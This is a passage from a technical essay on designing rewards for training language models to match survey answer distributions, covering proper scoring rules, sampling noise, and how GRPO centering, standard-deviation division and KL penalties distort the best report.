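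The atheists' floor is surprisingly low for such a small group. The floors cover 14 surveys, but the group sizes come only from Wave 82, which may have had unusually few atheists.

A model that reported the true shares for Muslims would still be about 0.089 away from the survey result. More than half of the fine-tuned model's distance for that group could be sampling noise, compared with about a seventh for white respondents. Under an improper distance, a false report can score slightly better than the truth, as the 3% example shows, so the noise floor isn't quite the best attainable score. Suh and colleagues trained with forward KL, so small groups made their targets noisier without changing the best report. A Wasserstein reward on the same data would have favoured dropping rare answers, most strongly for the smallest religious groups.

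Researchers handle this noise in different ways. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets into the *SimBench* benchmark, but judged that only five had enough participants for reliable answer shares within a demographic group. They left out combinations such as women aged 30 to 49 because these groups would have been smaller still. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* contrasts a World Values Survey group of 15 respondents with one of 350. To choose groups for fine-tuning, it ranks them by the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's error, so that a group doesn't qualify through noise alone. This helps with choosing groups but doesn't make the survey shares for small groups any less noisy.

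Large international surveys have noise too. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) splits each society's respondents into two halves and checks how well the halves agree on which societies rate a behaviour higher. It estimates that about a fifth of the variance in average ratings between societies comes from which people happened to answer.

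### If the target is large and fixed

The main objection to these concerns is that developers can avoid small samples. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), for example, always calculates the human answer shares from the full dataset, so they rest on "large, stable numbers". A question's observed shares also stay the same throughout training. Fitting a model to fixed shares seems to require only a distance that is smallest when the two distributions are equal, and every distance discussed here meets that condition.

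Jo similarly argues that cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule because the loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the human one. Cross-entropy is proper, but total variation is also lowest when the distributions match, and it is not proper. The earlier comparison of forward KL and the Wasserstein distance as training losses gives the objection some experimental support, since Suh and colleagues thought both losses led to predictions with much the same overall shape.

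The objection is right about questions whose results the policy has memorized or can read in the prompt. On other questions, the policy is in the position of Example B, even if the survey ended years ago. In that example, the best report under the absolute gap is 0.85 for a survey of 20 respondents, 0.87 for 100, and 0.90 for a very large survey. The mean belief is 0.66 in all three cases, so a larger survey makes the best report less truthful in this example.

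An improper reward can teach the policy to exaggerate during the first pass through the training data, when every question is new to it. If the policy later memorizes the training results, its reports on those questions will become correct under any of these distances, but it may still exaggerate when it is unsure. The policy gets no reward on questions outside the training set, so its reports there depend on the habits that carry over from training.

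The available evidence suggests that models are still far from knowing the answers to new survey questions. The distance between the survey results and the best fine-tuned model of Suh and colleagues was about three times the overall noise floor. Extrapolating from smaller training sets, they estimated that one of the models would still be at more than twice the floor with 25 times as much data. On *SimBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of 45 models with a score of 40.8, where giving every answer the same probability scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100. That was in 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

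Some of the remaining error could come from models that are confidently wrong instead of unsure. But variation that the policy can't predict from the prompt affects the best report in the same way as uncertainty, as with the hundred indistinguishable questions. The objection is stronger for smooth distances such as Jensen–Shannon divergence than for total variation or Wasserstein distance, because smooth distances distort the best report little when that variation is small.

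### One report for several groups

A policy can face the same problem when it knows every group's shares exactly. Suppose the prompt doesn't name a group, and the program compares one report with the yes shares of three groups, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, then averages the three penalties.

| Report | Average absolute gap | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **0.200** | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.267 | **0.080** |

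The best report is the median of the three shares (0.3) under the absolute gap and their mean (0.5) under the squared gap. If the first group's share rose from 0.9 to 0.99, the best report would rise to 0.53 under the squared gap but stay at 0.3 under the absolute gap. When two groups agree, the third group's exact share can therefore have no effect on the best report under the absolute gap.

The mean of 0.5 may not be the right answer either, because it is the average over groups, which equals the average over people only if the groups are the same size. If the first group made up 80% of the population, 78% of people would say yes. A developer who wants the average over people can weight each group's squared penalty by the group's population, provided the weights are fixed in advance and don't depend on the rewards.

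Naming the group in the prompt removes the need for a compromise, as long as the model uses the name. Suh and colleagues tested whether it does by asking a model for one education group's answers and comparing them with another group's real answers. After fine-tuning, the error grew with the difference in education, much as the gap between the real groups' answers did, even though the training data included only two of the six education groups. The model didn't show this pattern before fine-tuning.

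### Training on another model's predictions

*APPA* combines several of these choices. Srewa and colleagues designed it for federated learning, in which groups help train a shared model without handing over their raw data. They needed predicted targets because many groups had answered only some of the questions, as was the case for each country in GlobalOpinionQA.

The predictions come from a smaller model that *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trained on Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. Given a group's answer shares on a few questions, the model predicts that group's shares on other questions. Each group trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the parameters, which a server averages. This matched groups outside the training set about 4% better than training on all the data in one place. It converged in 634 rounds, compared with 1,180 epochs for training in one place,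 but each round included six epochs of local training, so the two counts don't measure the same amount of work.

*APPA* uses separate predictors for GlobalOpinionQA and OpinionQA and keeps them frozen while it trains the policy. One training step works as follows.

1. The policy receives a question that names no group and writes one decimal per option, adding up to 1.
2. The server sends this report to every group.
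3. Each group's predictor produces a target distribution, and the program scores the report against it.
4. The server combines the group scores into one reward and adds a smaller component for correct formatting.
5. PPO updates the policy, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The score in step 3 is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence on GlobalOpinionQA, and the Wasserstein-based alignment score of Santurkar and colleagues on OpinionQA.

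Srewa and colleagues compared three ways to combine the groups' scores: a plain average, the lowest score, and *APPA*'s method, which gives more weight to groups that have scored poorly so far. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned each model on the most common answer across groups. The scores below use the same distance as in training and are averaged over groups on test questions.

| Dataset and model | Untrained | After fine-tuning | Plain average | Lowest group | *APPA* |
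|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.682 | 0.786 | 0.839 | 0.834 | 0.861 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.664 | 0.785 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.848 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.810 | 0.824 |
| OpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.763 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.858 | 0.872 |
| OpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.872 |

The exception was Qwen3-0.6B on OpinionQA, where training on the lowest group score reached 0.823 and *APPA* only 0.780. *APPA* also raised the lowest group score over plain averaging, by up to 28% in a companion task where the model ranks the answers. When Qwen reported distributions, its lowest group score on GlobalOpinionQA rose by 15%, from 0.706 to 0.809.

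*APPA* has a higher average than the plain-average version in all five rows, even though the plain-average version trains directly on the quantity in the table. With perfect optimization, no other version could score a higher average on the training questions. Either the plain-average runs did not reach the best report under their own reward, or what they learned transferred less well to the test questions.

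When predictions replace survey results as the target, the best report under a squared penalty is the policy's expected value for the prediction. This equals the policy's mean belief about the group only if it expects the predictor's errors to average zero. Suppose the policy knows that 3% of a group holds an opinion and that the predictor always gives 8% for such questions. The best report is then 8%, even though the penalty is strictly proper.

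This can happen even with an unbiased predictor. For example, a predictor with the beliefs of Example B truthfully outputs 0.66 because its information doesn't settle whether the share is 0.9 or 0.3. A policy with information that the share is 0.9 would still earn the highest reward by reporting 0.66. Training on predictions discourages a policy from using any information about a group that the predictor lacks.

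Predictions do have an advantage for small groups. A survey of 18 people will often find that nobody holds a rare opinion, while a predictor that has learned from many groups and questions can still assign that opinion a few percent. Using predictions adds systematic error but reduces random error, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how accurate the predictor is. *APPA*'s test scores can't show whether it is, because they treat the predictor's outputs as the correct answers. A policy that reproduced all of the predictor's mistakes would have scored higher than one that matched the real surveys. Scoring the trained policies against real answers, for the group and question pairs that have them, would distinguish the two.

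## When the model samples answers instead of stating percentages

A policy that states percentages gives the program its whole report in one rollout. If the policy instead answers as a member of the group, each rollout contains one answer, and the report is the distribution those answers come from. The program has to estimate that distribution from a few rollouts, much as a survey estimates the group shares from a few respondents. Noise in the survey doesn't change the best report under a strictly proper reward, but noise in the rollouts can, because the policy can reduce that noise by giving the same answer every time.

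### One score for all the rollouts

GRPO compares the rollouts for a prompt with one another. An update has four steps, where $G$ is now the number of rollouts per prompt.

1. The policy writes $G$ rollouts, $y_1$ to $y_G$, and a parser extracts the answer $x_i$ from each.
2. The program gives rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$.
3. It subtracts the average reward of the $G$ rollouts. The result, $A_i = r_i - \bar r$, is the rollout's advantage, and the subtraction is called centering.
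4. The optimizer moves the parameters in the direction

$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i\,\nabla\log P(y_i),$$

where $P(y_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the text of rollout $i$. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. (Many versions also divide the advantages by their standard deviation.)

Centering normally reduces noise. If each reward depends only on its own rollout's answer, the other rollouts' rewards are independent of that answer, so subtracting them doesn't change the direction of the average update.

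If a developer pools the $G$ sampled answers, computes the distance once, and gives every rollout that score, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues tried this in a ten-step pilot run, and the gradient was zero at every step.

### Rewarding an answer by its popularity

Each rollout therefore needs its own reward. The simplest is the share of survey respondents who gave the same answer. *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this reward with PPO as a baseline. Its own method trains a model so that changing one attribute of a described person, such as education, shifts the model's answers as much as it shifts answers in the World Values Survey.

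If the policy gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the reward is that answer's observed share $o_i$, the expected reward is $\sum_i o_i p_i$. This is the linear score, so the best policy always gives the most popular answer. On the education item, a policy that matched the survey would earn 0.41 on average, and one that always said "top priority" would earn 0.54. A reward of 1 for matching the answer of a randomly chosen respondent has the same expected value and therefore the same problem.

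Luo and colleagues measured the result with the Wasserstein-based alignment score, multiplied by 100. For personas with one attribute besides the country, the baseline lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average from 81.3 to 80.4. It lowered Qwen3-8B's average over all levels of detail from 78.7 to 76.5. These small drops don't show how far the policies collapsed, because a collapsed policy can still score high. For example, always answering "top priority" would score 79 on the education item.

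A second baseline used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better, in this case the more popular one. A 51 to 49 split therefore gave the same signal as a 99 to 1 split. This training left Llama's score almost unchanged, at 81.6.

Their GRPO baseline also took account of how often the policy gave each answer. It rewarded a rollout with

$$\log\frac{\text{observed share of its answer}}{\text{share of its answer among the current rollouts}},$$

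with some smoothing, and limits at −2 and 2. If the program knew the policy's shares exactly and the limits never applied, training would settle where this ratio is the same for every answer, which is at the observed shares. But that holds only for a known target. The reward averages the logarithm of the observed share, as reverse KL does, so a policy with the beliefs of Example B would settle at 0.73 instead of 0.66. The baseline raised Llama's score to 83.9 and lowered Qwen's slightly, to 78.4.

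### A few rollouts favor a concentrated policy

A squared penalty avoids the logarithm, but estimating it from rollouts introduces a new bias. Suppose a developer scores a set of $G$ rollouts by the squared distance between their shares and the observed shares. Let $\hat p_i$ be the fraction of the rollouts that give answer $i$. Its mean is $p_i$ and its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)/G$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i(\hat p_i-o_i)^2=\sum_i(p_i-o_i)^2+\frac{1-\sum_i p_i^2}{G}.$$

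The first term is the Brier divergence. The second is the probability that two of the policy's answers differ, divided by $G$. This second term is zero for a policy that always gives the same answer, so it pulls the policy toward fewer distinct answers.

With two answers and an observed yes share of 0.7, the expected penalty is

$$2(p-0.7)^2+\frac{2p(1-p)}{G}.$$

Setting its slope to zero gives $p=(0.7G-0.5)/(G-1)$. The best policy samples yes 90% of the time with two rollouts, 77% with four, and 70.3% with 64. With a single rollout, the squares of $p$ cancel, so the penalty is linear and the best policy always samples yes.

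For $N$ answers, the best policy moves every share away from an even split:

$$p_i=o_i+\frac{o_i-1/N}{G-1}.$$

If this would make a share negative, the share becomes zero and the others adjust. On the education item, where the survey found about 54, 34, 8 and 4%, the best policy gives 58, 35, 6 and 1% with eight rollouts and 62, 36, 2 and 0% with four. Rare opinions thus shrink or disappear even though the penalty is squared and the target is known.

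Weather forecasters face the same problem with ensembles, which are several runs of a model from slightly different starting conditions. If they treat the fraction of runs with rain as a probability forecast, the usual scores favor ensembles with too little spread. Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson (2013) and Ferro (2014) proposed "fair" scores, which correct for the number of runs. Under a fair score, an ensemble does best on average when its runs come from the same distribution as the observation.

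For sampled answers, the correction concerns only the term $\sum_i\hat p_i^2$. This is the fraction of pairs of rollouts that agree, counting each rollout as a pair with itself. Counting only pairs of different rollouts gives an average of exactly $\sum_i p_i^2$, so the corrected penalty is

$$\text{fraction of different pairs that agree}-2\sum_i o_i\hat p_i+\sum_i o_i^2,$$

and its expected value is the Brier divergence. With a target of 0.7, three yes answers and one no get a corrected penalty of −0.12, while four yes answers get 0.18. The uncorrected penalties are 0.005 and 0.18. A single set can have a negative penalty, which is the credit it gets for disagreement among its rollouts.

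### Leaving a rollout out of its own comparison

The fair penalty is still one number for the whole set, so GRPO can't use it directly. Arabi and colleagues turn it into a separate reward for each rollout, which they call the witness advantage:

$$A_i=2\bigl(o(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\bigr).$$

Here $o(x_i)$ is the target share of the rollout's answer, and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the fraction of the other $G-1$ rollouts that gave the same answer. If the target is 70% yes and three of four rollouts are yes, each yes gets $2(0.70-0.67)=0.07$ and the no gets $2(0.30-0)=0.60$. The name comes from the maximum mean discrepancy, whose "witness function" measures how much the policy overproduces each answer.

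Before centering, this reward follows the gradient of the squared distance exactly, for any number of rollouts. Given the answer $x$ in one rollout, the others are independent draws from the policy, so $\hat p_{-i}(x)$ equals $p(x)$ on average. The average update is therefore

$$\sum_x p(x)\cdot 2\bigl(o(x)-p(x)\bigr)\nabla\log p(x)=2\sum_x\bigl(o(x)-p(x)\bigr)\nabla p(x),$$

since $p\,\nabla\log p=\nabla p$. The right-hand side is minus the gradient of $\sum_x(p(x)-o(x))^2$. If each rollout were included in its own comparison, the update would instead follow the biased penalty from the previous subsection, including the extra $(1-\sum_i p_i^2)/G$.

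The witness advantage is linear in the target share, so a policy that is uncertain about the share responds to its mean. With the beliefs in Example B, training settles at 0.66. Without centering, this reward therefore creates the same incentive as the Brier divergence.

GRPO centers the advantages, however, and this brings back some of the bias. When a rollout says yes, it lowers the rewards of all the other rollouts that said yes, because it appears in their comparisons. That lowers the average reward, which raises the first rollout's own advantage. The effect is largest for answers that many rollouts give. Arabi and colleagues prove that the average update after centering is

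$$-\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla\sum_x\bigl(p(x)-o(x)\bigr)^2+\frac1G\nabla\sum_x p(x)^2.$$

The second term again pushes the policy toward fewer answers. The corresponding penalty is smallest when answer $i$ has a share of $o_i+(o_i-1/N)/(G-2)$, as long as none of these shares is negative. For a target of 0.7, that share is 0.80 with four rollouts, 0.73 with eight and 0.703 with 64. The total variation distance from the target is at most $1/(G-2)$. With two rollouts, the comparisons cancel and the policy moves to the most popular answer.

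### Training a small model to sample correctly

Arabi and colleagues tested the centered witness advantage on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 64 rollouts per prompt. Their main prompts state the target, such as a coin's bias or the parameters of a binomial distribution, and ask for one draw. These experiments therefore test whether the policy can sample from a given distribution, without requiring it to predict anything. The researchers measured excess total variation, which is the distance between the samples and the target minus the distance a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws.

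| | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| New parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families of distributions | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

The first two rows leave out Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes. Cross-entropy fitted the targets better on familiar distribution families, but the model's general ability fell sharply. The comparison isn't quite fair to cross-entropy, because the cross-entropy run used a learning rate five times as high and had no penalty for moving away from the original model. For the coin with a 0.005 chance of heads, training with the witness advantage reduced the model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041.

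Adjusting the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities, helped much less. On the new families, using the best temperature for each target, chosen with knowledge of the answer, removed 19% of the excess distance, compared with 36% for the witness advantage. An entropy bonus, which rewards variety regardless of the target, made sampling on the training targets worse than no training.

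The researchers also tested two simpler rewards. The first repairs the shared score by splitting 256 rollouts into four sets of 64, scoring each set by its total variation distance, and subtracting the average of the four scores from each. This reward also favors policies that concentrate their answers. For example, if one answer has 90% of the target and 64 rare answers share the rest equally, a policy that always gives the main answer has an expected distance of 0.100, compared with 0.106 for a policy that samples from the target exactly. In training, the median distance outside the Zipf family started and ended at 0.55.

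The second keeps only the sign of the witness advantage, so each rollout gets +1, 0 or −1. On average this reduces total variation, except for answers too rare to appear reliably among the other rollouts. With 64 rollouts, the sign for an answer with a target share of 0.1% depends only on whether any other rollout gave that answer, so its average reward stays positive until the policy gives it about 1.1% of the time. The sign reward did about as well as the witness advantage outside the Zipf family, but on Zipf targets its median distance was 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the witness advantage.

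The sign reward has another defect, which these tests couldn't reveal because the prompts stated the target. If the policy is unsure of the target, the reward pushes it toward the median of the possible shares, as total variation does. In Example B, with many rollouts, the reward pushes the policy toward 0.90.

Arabi and colleagues trained on GlobalOpinionQA questions with the country's answer shares in the prompt, mixed with questions about drawing balls from an urn. Over three runs, training removed 80 to 92% of the excess distance on test prompts from both tasks, and 61 to 72% on an unseen task about the book preferences of demographic groups. When the prompts left out the shares and the model had to infer them from the country or the contents of the urn, the reduction was 56 to 69%. The MMLU score fell by 2.1 points, more than its margin of error, while the change in IFEval was within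 its margin.

### A fair average with the wrong credit

Sixty-four rollouts per prompt are expensive, and many developers use far fewer. Gao and colleagues studied sets of two, four and eight with the reward

$$r_i=2\,o(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i).$$

The reward's average over the rollouts equals a constant minus the fair penalty above. This average is therefore a strictly proper score for the whole set of rollouts, and the best policy matches the mean belief. Training can still go wrong because of how GRPO divides credit among the rollouts.

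A rollout that repeats a common answer lowers its own reward and the rewards of the other rollouts that gave that answer. To increase the average reward, an optimizer has to count both effects. Gao and colleagues prove that the effect on the other rollouts gets a weight of 1 in the true gradient, 0 when nothing is subtracted from the rewards, and $-1/(G-1)$ in GRPO. Centering therefore credits a rollout for lowering the rewards of the others, which is why they compare GRPO to a tournament.

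For example, suppose the target is 70% yes and there are two rollouts. If one answers yes and the other no, their rewards are 1.4 and 0.6, so yes gets a positive advantage. If both answer yes, each gets 0.4 and both advantages are zero. The advantages are also zero if both answer no. The only updates therefore favor yes, no matter how often the policy already gives that answer.

The table shows the share of yes answers at which training settles for a known target of 0.70, calculated from the formulas in both papers. Every row assumes that the policy can reach any distribution.

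| Reward for a rollout | Centered? | 2 rollouts | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target share of its answer | either way | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 × (target share − share among all rollouts) | no | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 2 × (target share − share among all rollouts) | yes | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 2 × (target share − share among the others) | no | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
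| 2 × (target share − share among the others) | yes | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 2 × target share − share among the others | no | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 × target share − share among the others | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Adding rollouts doesn't fix the reward in the last two rows, because the policy never gets full credit for avoiding repetition, with or without centering. Gao and colleagues correct this with Team-GRPO, which recomputes the total reward without each rollout in turn and credits that rollout with the change in the set's average. For this reward and at least three rollouts, multiplying the share among the others by $2(G-1)/(G-2)$ has the same effect on the average update. This multiplier is 3 for four rollouts and 2.33 for eight. With two rollouts, no multiplier works, and Team-GRPO needs a baseline estimated partly from other prompts. Team-GRPO settles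 at 0.70 for every set size.

The experiments followed these predictions closely. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on GlobalOpinionQA with prompts that asked it to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country but didn't state the shares. After 200 steps, they estimated the model's squared distance from the survey on 510 new questions, using the fair formula with 32 samples. The untrained model's distance was 0.197.

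| Method | 2 rollouts | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| No centering | 0.131 | same average update | same average update |
| Centered witness advantage | same as GRPO | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two rollouts, GRPO made the model collapse. On 97% of test items, at least 90% of its samples gave the same answer. Team-GRPO, also with two rollouts, reduced the distance to less than half the untrained model's. At eight rollouts, the centered witness advantage performed similarly, as expected given its small remaining bias.

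Across 13 combinations of method and set size, the predicted and measured probabilities of the most common answer correlated at 0.995. The predictions assumed that the policy had accurate information about the survey shares. It lacked that information on new questions, which must account for some of the remaining distance of about 0.08, and no reward can remove that part. A simpler experiment avoided this complication by giving four options fixed values and adding a bonus for variety. In each of the 12 runs with an exact prediction, the absolute differences between the trained and predicted probabilities added up to at most 0.018.

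### A running average and an accuracy reward

Ma and colleagues store a running average for each question and group to reduce the noise from having few rollouts. When a respondent from the group comes up, the program mixes the eight new rollouts into the average with a weight of 0.2. It then picks one of the respondent's groups at random and computes the reward described earlier, which is the observed share of the rollout's answer minus the stored share.

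For ordered answers, the reward uses cumulative shares:

$$\sum_{k\ge x_i}\left(O_k-\bar P_k\right),$$

where $O_k$ is the observed share of answers up to $k$ and $\bar P_k$ is the stored one. The two versions follow the gradients of half the Brier divergence and half the Cramér distance, so with exact stored shares both favor the mean belief. The stored shares do include the rollout being scored, but it usually makes up only about a fortieth of the average. By the same calculation as above, the version for unordered answers would settle at 0.71 for a target of 0.70.

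The accuracy reward causes a bigger distortion. Each rollout gets another 1 if its answer matches the respondent's, with the same weight as the distribution reward. If the policy can't tell the members of a group apart, the expected accuracy reward for an answer is its observed share, and the total becomes $2o-p$. With the unordered version and a target of 0.70, training settles at 0.90. With the ordered version, on the education item, it settles at 74% "top priority" and 26% "important but not a top priority", with nothing for the other two answers. (This ignores centering and the division by the standard deviation.) The combined reward is therefore improper, although its distribution part is very nearly proper.

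If the attributes in the prompt determined every respondent's answer, there would be no conflict, because predicting each person's answer correctly would also produce the right group shares. The accuracy column shows that real respondents are much less predictable. These results are for new respondents answering the training questions, averaged over three runs for each trained model.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Correlation of group differences |
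|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 0.169 | 0.218 |
| Forward KL | 0.472 | 0.008 | 0.077 |
| Accuracy reward only | 0.516 | 0.104 | 0.301 |
| Accuracy and distribution | 0.524 | 0.068 | 0.329 |

The correlation in the last column measures whether groups differ from the whole sample in the same direction in the model as in the survey. Adding the distribution reward raised this correlation too, but the divergence was still nine times as large as with forward KL. On new questions, the divergence was about three times as large (0.088 against 0.031). The accuracy reward pulls the model toward popular answers, which would explain a gap in this direction. But the forward-KL model also had a different starting point and a prompt without reasoning. Ma and colleagues used only one weighting of the two rewards, so the results don't show how much of the gap the accuracy reward caused.

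The forward-KL model's low correlation probably comes from its targets. For each respondent, the program picked one of up to 13 groups at random and used that group's shares as the target, but the prompt didn't identify the group, so the best report is the average over all the respondent's groups. If Republicans differ from the whole sample by 20 points and the respondent's other groups don't differ at all, this average moves by only about 1.5 points, which sampling noise can easily hide. The distribution reward doesn't average across groups in this way because it compares the pooled answers of Republicans with the Republican shares.

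One question asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. In the survey, 52% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans said "a great deal". The model trained with both rewards gave 51% for Democrats and 25% for Republicans. The model trained for accuracy alone gave 46% and 50%, wrongly putting Republicans above Democrats.

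## How the rest of the training objective changes the incentive

The accuracy reward in Ma and colleagues' training loop made a nearly proper reward improper. Other parts of a training objective can do the same, including some that developers use by default. In the cases below, the policy again states percentages, so each rollout contains a complete report.

### Changes that leave the best report alone

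A change to the reward preserves the model's incentive if it leaves the ranking of reports by expected reward unchanged. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does this, and so does adding any quantity that doesn't depend on the report. The added quantity can depend on the survey result, because it still shifts every report's expected reward equally. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of strictly proper scores is also strictly proper, so a developer can add the Brier and Cramér divergences together. But multiplying the reward by something that depends on the survey result can change the ranking, as the entropy weight in *SHALA-LLM* does.

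Most training programs also penalize output they can't parse. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search news articles and forecast events, using a proper score plus such a format penalty. They prove that the penalty is harmless if some best-forecasting policy always writes valid output, because that policy loses nothing to the penalty and no other policy can gain from it. The penalty can still change the path training takes.

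Subtracting the rollouts' average reward doesn't distort training on stated reports, even though it distorted training on sampled answers. The report in one rollout doesn't affect the rewards of the others, so the subtraction only multiplies the average update by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the number of rollouts.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO also divides the centered rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that this division makes a model overconfident even when its reward is strictly proper.

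Two rollouts in Example A show why. One reports the true 70% yes and the other reports 90%. If the respondent says yes, their Brier penalties are 0.18 and 0.02. If the respondent says no, they are 0.98 and 1.62. The exaggerated report is therefore better by 0.16 after a yes and worse by 0.64 after a no, so the truthful report is ahead by 0.08 on average. After dividing by the standard deviation, however, the better rollout gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, regardless of the size of the difference. The exaggerated report has the lower penalty 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4.

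With more rollouts the effect is less abrupt. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of the rewards across rollouts when the respondent gives answer $i$. Ye and colleagues prove that, for a large number of rollouts, the average update is the one that a proper score would give to a policy with different beliefs:

$$\tilde q_i \propto \frac{q_i}{\sigma_i+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose there are two answers and all the rollouts report close to $p$. Under any smooth proper score, $\sigma$ is then proportional to $1-p$ for a yes and to $p$ for a no. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the odds of the altered target equal the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current report. When the true share is 0.70 and the reports are near 0.70, the target is 0.84. Once the reports reach 0.84, the target is 0.93, and it keeps moving until the policy reports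 the highest number it can. Switching from the Brier score to the logarithmic score wouldn't help, because the ratio of the two standard deviations is the same.

Bereket and Leskovec found this behavior in two experiments. The first used 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes answers, and a minimal model that chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99. With the division, the model ended up choosing 0.01 for every category with a true rate below one half and 0.99 for every category with a rate above it. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell, and its reward was the logarithmic score of its predictions against results from real CRISPR experiments. The calibration errors below are average gaps between reported probabilities and actual frequencies, after sorting the reports into ten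 bins.

| Training method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| RLOO (subtracts the other rollouts' average) | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

Removing one operation fixed the problem. Accuracy hardly differs between the rows, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. In the gene experiments, GRPO's validation reward began to fall early, but the researchers evaluated it at the same late step as the other methods, so its figure reflects the result of continued training rather than the best GRPO could do.

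They suspected that the division would cause overconfidence under strictly proper scores in general. Ye and colleagues show that with three or more answers, it can also flatten a report or move probability between answers. For example, suppose a group splits 45, 30 and 25%, and two rollouts report 45, 30, 25 and 40, 35, 25. The truthful report has the lower expected Brier penalty, 0.645 against 0.650, but it scores better only when the respondent gives the first answer. The flatter report scores better the other 55% of the time, so the division favors it.

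In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the reports became too concentrated. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division and compared the two versions after 39 steps. With a Brier reward, the average Brier penalty on new events was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. With a logarithmic reward, it was 0.779 and 0.687. The untrained model scored 0.731 and a uniform guess 0.771, so training with the division made the model's forecasts worse than they were before training. The division mostly harmed calibration, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

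A large survey doesn't remove the problem. In Example B, suppose the rollouts all report yes shares close to 0.66 and the penalty is the squared gap. With probability 0.6, the survey result is 0.9 and the highest report earns the highest reward. After dividing by the standard deviation, being closest counts as much when the result is 0.9 as when it is 0.3, although 0.3 is further from the reports. The division therefore removes the benefit of squaring the gap, and the reports move towards the median, 0.9, just as they would under the absolute gap.

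If the policy knows the survey result, there is only one possible standard deviation for a given set of rollouts, and dividing by it changes only the size of the step. *SocialRL* (2026) derives this result for large groups of rollouts and treats the factor as part of the learning rate. That may be why few people questioned the division in mathematics training, where each problem has a fixed answer. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.526 on school mathematics problems with standard GRPO, and 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs without the division or the usual length adjustment. These differences are about as large as those between repeated runs.

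The evidence on sampled answers is less clear. When Gao and colleagues added the division to GRPO on GlobalOpinionQA, the squared distance rose from 0.491 to 0.508 with two rollouts and from 0.181 to 0.207 with four. Subtracting the average had already distorted both runs badly, so they are weak evidence of what the division would do to an otherwise unbiased method.

Several later projects leave out the standard-deviation step. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) drops it when using a Brier reward, saying that it can amplify small differences into extreme updates. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes the change in objective to this step rather than to subtracting the mean.

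### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers often penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Srewa and colleagues subtract $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy's outputs and the reference model's. This divergence compares the two models and doesn't involve the survey. Its purpose is to keep training from damaging the model's other abilities.

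A quadratic stand-in shows its effect on the report. Let the policy's mean belief be 0.7 and the reference model's report 0.5, and give the pull towards the reference a weight of 0.25. The best report minimizes

$$(p-0.7)^2+0.25\,(p-0.5)^2,$$

which gives $p=(0.7+0.25\times0.5)/1.25=0.66$. The survey penalty is still strictly proper, but the sum isn't.

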